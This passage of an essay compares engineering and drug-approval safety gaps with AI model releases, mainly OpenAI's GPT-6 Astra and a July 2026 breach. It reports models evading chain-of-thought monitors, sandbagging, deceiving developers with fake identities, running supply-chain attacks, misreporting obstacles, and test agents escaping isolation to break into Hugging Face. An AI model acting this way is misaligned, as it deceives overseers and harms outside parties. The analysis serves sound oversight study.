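NASA normally made contractors prove that their hardware was ready. McDonald said Marshall's staff questioned him hard over tiny manufacturing defects, and he thought they were right to. On the night of 27 January, the burden of proof shifted. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, adding that he had not noticed the change until days later.

Nobody could have supplied such proof. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints did not fail the next morning, so a supposed proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

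The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that reviewers accept a claim only if they are 95 per cent sure of it, and that they put the chance of a joint failing in the cold at one in four. They can accept neither that the launch is safe nor that it is unsafe. The shuttle therefore stays on the ground if the contractor has to prove safety, but flies with a one in four chance of disaster if the engineers have to prove danger. The first rule allows a launch only when the chance of failure is 5 per cent or less, while the second allows one at any chance below 95 per cent.

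NASA reversed the burden of proof again a few hours later. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch pad could damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's space division, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to launch. One of them told that morning's meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Under the usual rule, this meant that NASA should not launch. Aldrich took it to mean a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and noted that Rockwell had not asked him to stop the launch. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Rogers Commission criticised NASA for apparently requiring proof of danger, while also finding Rockwell's advice ambiguous.

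Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, saw a similar reversal in the company's March 2025 statement of its approach to safety. He wrote on X that the statement seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them, an approach he called very dangerous for advanced AI. He did not point to a particular release.

OpenAI's later practice has not always fitted his description. In August 2026 it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. NASA was supposed to reason the same way about cold O-rings. But OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards only once the company has judged a model highly capable in a dangerous area, so short or weak testing makes release easier.

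### The Boeing 737 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills the opening for an emergency exit that an airline doesn't need.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts had been missing from the door plug since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), describes how the plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch during earlier flights until it came free. The aircraft had made 154 flights by then. The pilots' routine checks could not have revealed the movement, and the cabin's wall panels covered the plug on the inside. Michigan Public (2025) adds that just one of the four bolts could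 have prevented the blowout.

AvGeekery's *Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 NTSB Report* says that workers at Boeing's factory opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets beside it, and someone closed it the next day. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a part that the company had already accepted. The record would have listed the bolts and called for an inspection once they were reinstalled. Nobody created one, so no inspection took place, as the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains. Boeing's procedures reserved the job for specialised technicians, and none of them was at work when the plug was closed. A photograph supplied by Boeing shows the closed plug without its bolts, so anyone who knew what to look for could have seen the problem before the wall panels went on.

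Nobody approved the work on the plug, unlike Challenger's launch, which too many people approved while knowing too little. There is no evidence that anyone chose to skip the inspection, and investigators never found out who opened the plug or who put it back.

The known safety gap was the removal procedure, not the missing bolts, which nobody responsible for the aircraft knew about. The NTSB found that the procedure was hard to use and that Boeing had recorded problems with compliance for at least ten years. Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had accepted the company's corrective action, but the problems continued. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the regulator's ineffective supervision as a contributing factor. The NTSB was right to place the blame on the people who had known about the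 procedure's problems for years, because a worker who has never learned that a form exists has not ignored it.

### The test in India

Outsiders seldom have such detailed evidence about the release of an AI model. Some has come from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, former staff and board members testified about how the company had approved new models. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous remark, though lawyers choose the questions and witnesses may have old quarrels with the defendants.

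Several of the disputes concern the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to review risky releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that some employees believed the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft began without the safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand.

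Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified at the trial that launching test versions in India without initial approval showed OpenAI failing to uphold its own safety process, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That comparison may well be right, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI followed its own process in India.

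Sworn testimony and Microsoft's eventual admission are strong evidence that the test lacked approval, so it counts as unauthorised. It is less clear who was responsible, because Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI's employees could have followed all their own rules and still seen their model reach the public unreviewed. A safety board shared by two companies needs a way to stop either from starting alone, such as withholding the model until the board approves its use. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board let the wider launch proceed remains second-hand. TechCrunch reports that the test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board of directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

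### Disputed assurances about GPT-4

Another dispute concerns what Altman told the directors about three new features of GPT-4. According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book on Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, he said in late 2022 that the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. In 2024, OpenAI responded to Toner's wider criticisms by saying that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded that product safety concerns had not led to it. That conclusion does not establish whether his statement about the features was accurate.

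If Hagey's account is right, Toner asked about the safety board's approval, as every director in that position should. Such approvals are on record, and anyone entitled to see the minutes can check them quickly. The account shows that the board of directors would have made its decision on false information if nobody had asked, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the other two features without approval.

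The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, is about whether it needed the safety board's approval. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model had to go to the safety board, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati's broader concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She still supported his return in 2023 because she feared that the company would otherwise fall apart, which makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy.

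Musk's lawyer went further than these witnesses. Piedmont Exedra reports that he contended Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. An expert witness said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming the lawyer would prove it. Two former colleagues claimed under oath that Altman gave a false assurance, but the unreviewed release is only an allegation.

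OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had sued over the nonprofit's mission and money, so the verdict isn't evidence of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

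The procedure was flawed no matter who was telling the truth. Murati should have been able to check a written rule or a written opinion from the lawyers to find out whether the model needed a review. Instead, she got the answer by word of mouth from the chief executive, who was also responsible for getting the product out. Even an honest executive can misremember what a lawyer told him, and he is more likely to do so in favour of the answer he hoped for.

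### Models released before their safety reports

In 2025, several developers released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first model card, a short report on the model, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

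A release can be authorised even if its report is missing. Each company may have held a full internal review, and nothing public suggests that staff bypassed one. But without the reports, outsiders had no record to check. Until xAI published its card, they had only Hendrycks' word that the tests had taken place, which put them in much the same position as Murati.

A small update to a model that the developer has already tested may not need a long report of its own. Calling a release experimental is a weaker excuse for omitting one when the public can use the model, because the label doesn't change what someone with bad intentions can do with the model.

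### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the company's normal process, and OpenAI has documented what went wrong. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in a post in early May. The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update because of the good metrics and wrote afterwards that this had been the wrong call.

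The people who approved the update had the authority to do so and knew of the testers' doubts, but they were poorly informed about how much weight to give them. Like Boisjoly, the testers had noticed a problem through close inspection but could not quantify it. OpenAI should also have been more cautious about the metrics, because a flattering model is likely to please users in a short trial. The fault that worried the testers may therefore have helped produce the good results that outweighed their opinion.

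The chatbot update differed greatly from the Challenger launch. No one expected it to kill users immediately, and OpenAI could restore the old version within days. It is often reasonable to launch such a product despite a vague doubt and watch what happens. The argument is weaker for harm that a rollback can't undo, such as when a user in a crisis has already followed bad advice.

OpenAI said it would change the procedure so that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good and the evidence was a matter of judgement. Testers' doubts would then carry more weight than they did in April, but testers would not have a veto, because somebody else still decides whether a doubt is serious enough to block the launch.

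## Release on conditions, and what happens to the conditions

An organisation that knows of a safety gap can release the product with the gap still open and attach conditions, such as limited access, an added safeguard or a date for the fix. This can be reasonable, but the conditions protect people only while somebody enforces them. For example, NASA's booster manager waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row, so it did not prevent any of those launches.

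A complete conditional release has six parts:

1. A written statement of the gap.
2. An owner, who is responsible for closing it.
3. A compensating measure, which covers the gap in the meantime.
4. Limits on who may use the product and for what.
5. An expiry date, when the permission ends unless someone renews it.
6. A trigger, meaning an event or test result that ends the release early, and a person with the power to act on it.

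Expiry dates fail most visibly, because the organisation can extend them. A compensating measure can fail unnoticed if nobody has tested it against the problem it is supposed to cover. Limits on use come under pressure when a product succeeds, because customers find new uses for it. By the time the trigger for withdrawal is met, many people may depend on the product, and whoever tries to withdraw it will face more opposition than at launch.

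Together, these failures can raise the risk far above the level first accepted. Suppose a gap carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious accident each month, and a manager accepts it for six months. The total risk is about 3 per cent. If she keeps extending the date until three years have passed, the total rises to 16.5 per cent. If the number of users also doubles each year, and the monthly risk with it, the total is more than a third. The manager was never asked to approve a risk that large, which nobody would have accepted at the start.

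### Drugs approved before the final trials

The US Food and Drug Administration has allowed conditional releases of medicines since 1992. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, for example that it shrinks tumours. In return, the company has to run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined how well this worked. By the end of 2021, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, and 104 of them still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, or 34 per cent, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Some were only slightly late, but four were five to nearly twelve years overdue.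 Those 35 made up 13 per cent of all 278 approvals, although some finished trials may also have run late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

Approving a drug on the condition that the company finishes a trial can slow that trial. The company earns money while the trial is unfinished and may lose the approval if the trial fails, so it has little reason to hurry. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor also have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

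A company can even satisfy the FDA without showing the clinical benefit its trials were meant to confirm. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still pending. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine uses received regular approval without that evidence.

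Withdrawing an approval can take years even after a trial clearly fails. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this. The approval lasted until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, required companies to report on progress twice a year, and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. The first change probably matters most, because the FDA can apply it while the company still needs approval.

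The FDA may have been right to approve these drugs even though their trials are overdue. For someone with advanced cancer, a drug that will probably help can be worth having years before it is proven to work. But the record shows that even a regulator with legal powers has trouble enforcing a condition once the product is on sale.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office accepted its Horizon accounting system on 24 September 1999, knowing that important faults were unresolved. ICL Pathway, part of the Fujitsu group, had built Horizon to record transactions and produce the accounts of thousands of branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable for money missing from their accounts. During a live trial that year, accounting data from some branches had not matched the data in the Post Office's central systems.

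Documents from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry show that the acceptance came with conditions. ICL Pathway had to deal with the open faults, partly by adding a check for mismatched accounting data. The national rollout paused until the two sides had judged ICL Pathway's progress, and resumed in January 2000. An internal task force had criticised the quality of the branch counter software in 1998. An audit entry from May 2000 records that ICL Pathway's managers had accepted the cost of maintaining that software instead of rewriting it.

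The Post Office went on to use Horizon data as evidence in prosecutions, which required far greater reliability than bookkeeping. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the figures as proof that the sub-postmaster had stolen the money or falsified the accounts. An error that might have taken an accountant an hour to resolve could now send someone to prison, so even a very low fault rate was dangerous. At a hypothetical rate of one wrong weekly account in 10,000, a network of 18,000 branches would produce about 94 wrong accounts a year.

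Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In the first volume of the inquiry's report, from July 2025, Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation kept claiming that its data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

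The Post Office accepted the system in 1999 on the basis that its accounts could be wrong, so no one should later have told a court that they could not be wrong. The 1999 decision does not explain everything that followed, because later versions brought new faults, and other people decided to prosecute and to withhold evidence from defendants.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could build an attack that, as soon as a hardened browser opened a file, escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer.

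OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release despite the model's Critical rating, but one of those safeguards has a safety gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering or acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

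OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It had found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the company also said Astra could not yet consistently disguise its reasoning on more complicated problems. Still, OpenAI's model card, as quoted by The Stack, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

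OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no threshold that applies directly to this gap. It lists deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards as research topics, without the High and Critical levels that apply to cyberattacks. A fall in monitorability can therefore block a release only if someone decides that it makes the safeguards against another danger insufficient, which is harder to argue than that a model failed a test.

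To compensate, OpenAI extended a monitoring system it already used internally to every external use in which Astra operates tools. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Because they check actions too, they can still catch some misbehaviour by a model that conceals its reasoning. OpenAI also argued that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

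Worse monitorability can cancel out better behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model attempts something unauthorised in 10 of every million tasks and the monitor misses a tenth of the attempts, so one goes unnoticed. If a newer model makes 5 attempts per million tasks and the monitor misses three tenths of them, 1.5 go unnoticed. A model that is harder to monitor may also be flagged less often just because it hides more, so the measurements of behaviour and monitorability are not fully independent.

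OpenAI also limited access. On the first day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, only some cybersecurity customers got the model. Other paying customers were to follow, but users on the free tier and the cheapest plan were excluded. A small group of testers received the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Everyone else got a version trained to refuse such requests. The model refused 91.5 per cent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59 per cent for Sol. The test requests were deliberately difficult, and there are further safeguards if the model fails to refuse. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would get past this layer with a probability of 59 per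 cent.

The conditions for relaxing these limits are much vaguer than the limits. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and said it would adjust them to reduce interruptions and expand access. This was reasonable because the checks can also stop legitimate defensive work. But neither of its two launch posts specifies a test result required before relaxing the limits. The posts also don't name an owner for the monitorability gap or a date for reviewing it, though the company may have both internally.

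New uses arrived within a month. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on 29 September the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously gives a monitor much more to watch than a chatbot that answers one question. OpenAI documented the new product, which is better than assuming the old assessment covered it.

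OpenAI enforced some of its conditions before the launch. It had paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and teams whose internal work on Astra did not meet the new controls had to stop that work until they complied. Both measures interrupted work, which distinguishes the case from NASA's waivers.

In everyday use, a pause by the monitor does not always end the task. It does for customers who connect through OpenAI's API, but a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may instead be asked to review the action and can then let it continue. This leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. Bensinger adds that OpenAI told two members of Congress that week that it was still developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

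### The British tests with safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September. It placed the model in a simulated internet and switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often attacked software outside the scope of its task. It ran supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people then install. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

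OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would go beyond its task, using the hardest problems from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It set traps to detect whether a model attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. The two organisations ranked the models in opposite orders.

| Model | OpenAI: tests in which the model went for the trap | AISI: runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
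|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both results may be right. OpenAI built its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to leave an evaluation's own systems alone without learning to respect other people's software. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures did not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI should have included that caveat at launch, because finding no failures in this test was one of the main results in favour of release.

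AISI's 29.2 per cent result shows what Astra might do if the compensating measures failed. It does not measure how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, where OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI also warned that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result is relevant when the developer reports that one of the compensating measures has become weaker.

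Astra frequently asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking for permission is an improvement only if someone is there to refuse it. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

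Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI later tested the models against stronger defences, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results still suggest that OpenAI's access limits have to restrict a more capable model with each version, since a successful attack now costs less than half as much.

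### Objections to releasing Astra

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask why the company had deployed a model that it knew was better at evading monitoring, weeks after its agents had broken into other firms (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He accused OpenAI of appearing to put performance and profit ahead of public safety. He also asked whether the company had rejected any recommendations from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

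OpenAI's published answer to the first question is that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the first place. This is a serious argument, but AISI's results make it weaker than it looked at launch. Outsiders will find the question about the committee harder to settle, because the launch posts report OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient but not who disagreed.

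Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra's own reasoning than by the prospect that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until no human could follow how a model reached its decisions. This worry comes closer to Vaughan's idea of a first acceptance that sets a precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had earlier spoken about the test in India, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. One company's restraint would not be enough, because a competitor could treat Astra's level of monitorability as the new starting point.

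### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic deals with dangerous cyber abilities by offering closely related models under different restrictions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, describes Fable 5.1 as a general product built on the restricted Mythos tier. Only members of the Project Glasswing programme can use the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Google likewise gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with looser cyber restrictions.

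Such an arrangement has an advantage over a promise to supervise use closely, because membership of the programme is clear-cut and the developer can remove a customer who breaks the rules. It also lets defenders find flaws before attackers get equally strong tools. But the safety of the public version depends entirely on its safeguards, because anyone who gets past them can use the underlying ability.

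Vetting users also does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. AISI is a government institute that specialises in testing dangerous models, which makes it about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find. Even for well-intentioned users, restricted access therefore needs a second condition that limits what the model can reach.

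### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement to CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for either staying within the scope of its task and authorisation or telling the user accurately what work it had done (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

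Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence makes an agent more useful to customers, but it can also lead the agent to push past obstacles meant to stop it.

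This decision differs from the pattern of the O-rings and the foam. OpenAI had a planned date, a developer conference the following day and a close competitor, but it still stopped the release because of a bad result. However, it was under unusual scrutiny. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, and on 20 September a different OpenAI model had got around a block on internet access during training. It is hard to know whether the same scores would have stopped a launch without that scrutiny.

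Outsiders could not check the standard either. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failures. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate selling such a car. He acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

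OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead of releasing a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, but nothing in the article shows that the date affected OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises higher scores on professional work and a token price 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's.

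The system card for the new model is less reassuring about one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Omitting an obstacle may be less serious than misstating what was done, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far better than the version OpenAI withheld. But OpenAI published no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had accepted a smaller version of the same fault.

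GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. OpenAI disclosed both changes and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. GPT-6 Astra was itself less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had accepted some loss of monitorability in each of two releases in eleven weeks. NASA's engineers similarly judged each burned seal against the previous one. Measuring each model against a fixed minimum, such as the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor must catch, would show the total decline.

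### Doubts about models that nobody outside has seen

A week after that launch, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in tests. Researchers said some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

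The sources are anonymous and some work outside the two companies, so the article can't show what share of employees hold these views. The reported concealment does fit what OpenAI had already published about both Astra models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, but OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against that prediction.

These employees clearly still see the gap as a safety problem, whereas hardly anyone would still be objecting if it had been fully normalised. The danger they describe is closer to that at Thiokol in late 1985, when engineers were worried and the people who could stop the work were under other pressures.

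One proposal in the article is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but there would be no public release at which the developer publishes a system card and outsiders can object. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. A company that keeps a model internal would still need all six parts of a conditional release, since its own employees would be the users.

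### Taking a release back

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the conditions after release. It can cut off one customer, block a type of request or switch the model off for everyone, in principle within hours. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days. A drug regulator can't act as quickly, because people already have the drug at home.

This makes a conditional release of a hosted model easier to defend, but only for harm that happens slowly enough to be stopped. Mint reports that in the 20 September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI claims that Astra can do six hours of apartment hunting in under ten minutes. At that pace, an agent could do about 90 hours of human work in two and a half hours. Even a correct alarm may fail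 to prevent harm unless someone is ready to act on it or the system stops the agent automatically, before anyone investigates.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't delete those copies, so it can't enforce an expiry date or a limit on access. Safeguards have to be built into the model, and users can remove them with further training. In October 2026, AISI examined one such safeguard for biological models, removing dangerous material from the training data, and found it effective but not necessarily durable against further training. Tests before release therefore matter far more, because no later decision can correct their mistakes.

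Unlike the Post Office in 1999, AI developers often publish known safety gaps, which is a clear advantage. On the day Astra launched, anyone could read that the model was harder to monitor. But publication does not let readers enforce the conditions. A drug company cannot declare its own trial successful and convert its approval, whereas OpenAI writes the conditions for Astra, judges whether the model meets them and decides when to relax them. AISI could test the model and Blumenthal could demand answers, but neither had the authority to delay the release.

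## Warnings and resumed tests at OpenAI before the July 2026 breach

In the summer of 2026, before it launched Astra, OpenAI had another safety gap, and even its own staff seem to have known only parts of it. In July, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff had noticed related problems at least three times since late May, and each time OpenAI continued testing, once after a repair.

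Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI gives dates and outcomes in both but identifies its staff only by role and explains little of their reasoning.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI switches off many safeguards for such tests, so safety depends mainly on isolation. Each agent was supposed to work alone and, on many tasks, without internet access. But the agents could install software from a shared internal server, and they used it as an improvised message board.

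### Late May and 27 June

OpenAI later traced the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone noticed at the time. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain whom it told or whether it could have stopped the work. The agents kept using the server through June.

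The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* puts this more strongly, saying that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team did know, but OpenAI has not explained where the information went, so it is unclear whether the company as a whole knew.

The delay also affected the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs behind this model, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits. Repairing the server later could not remove what the model had learned. The open gap had made the danger worse, as NASA's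 stronger leak check had done by damaging the seals it was meant to test.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

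The test was supposed to confine the hacking to practice targets, but the responders had established that the agents were working on OpenAI's own network. The run continued despite this known safety gap. The advice may have seemed reasonable because ExploitGym asks models to hack, so traffic that would be alarming from an office laptop might seem normal from this test. The responders also may not have known how far the agents had got. According to OpenAI's later investigation, agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, but responders found evidence of this only in July.

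### The outage and the restart

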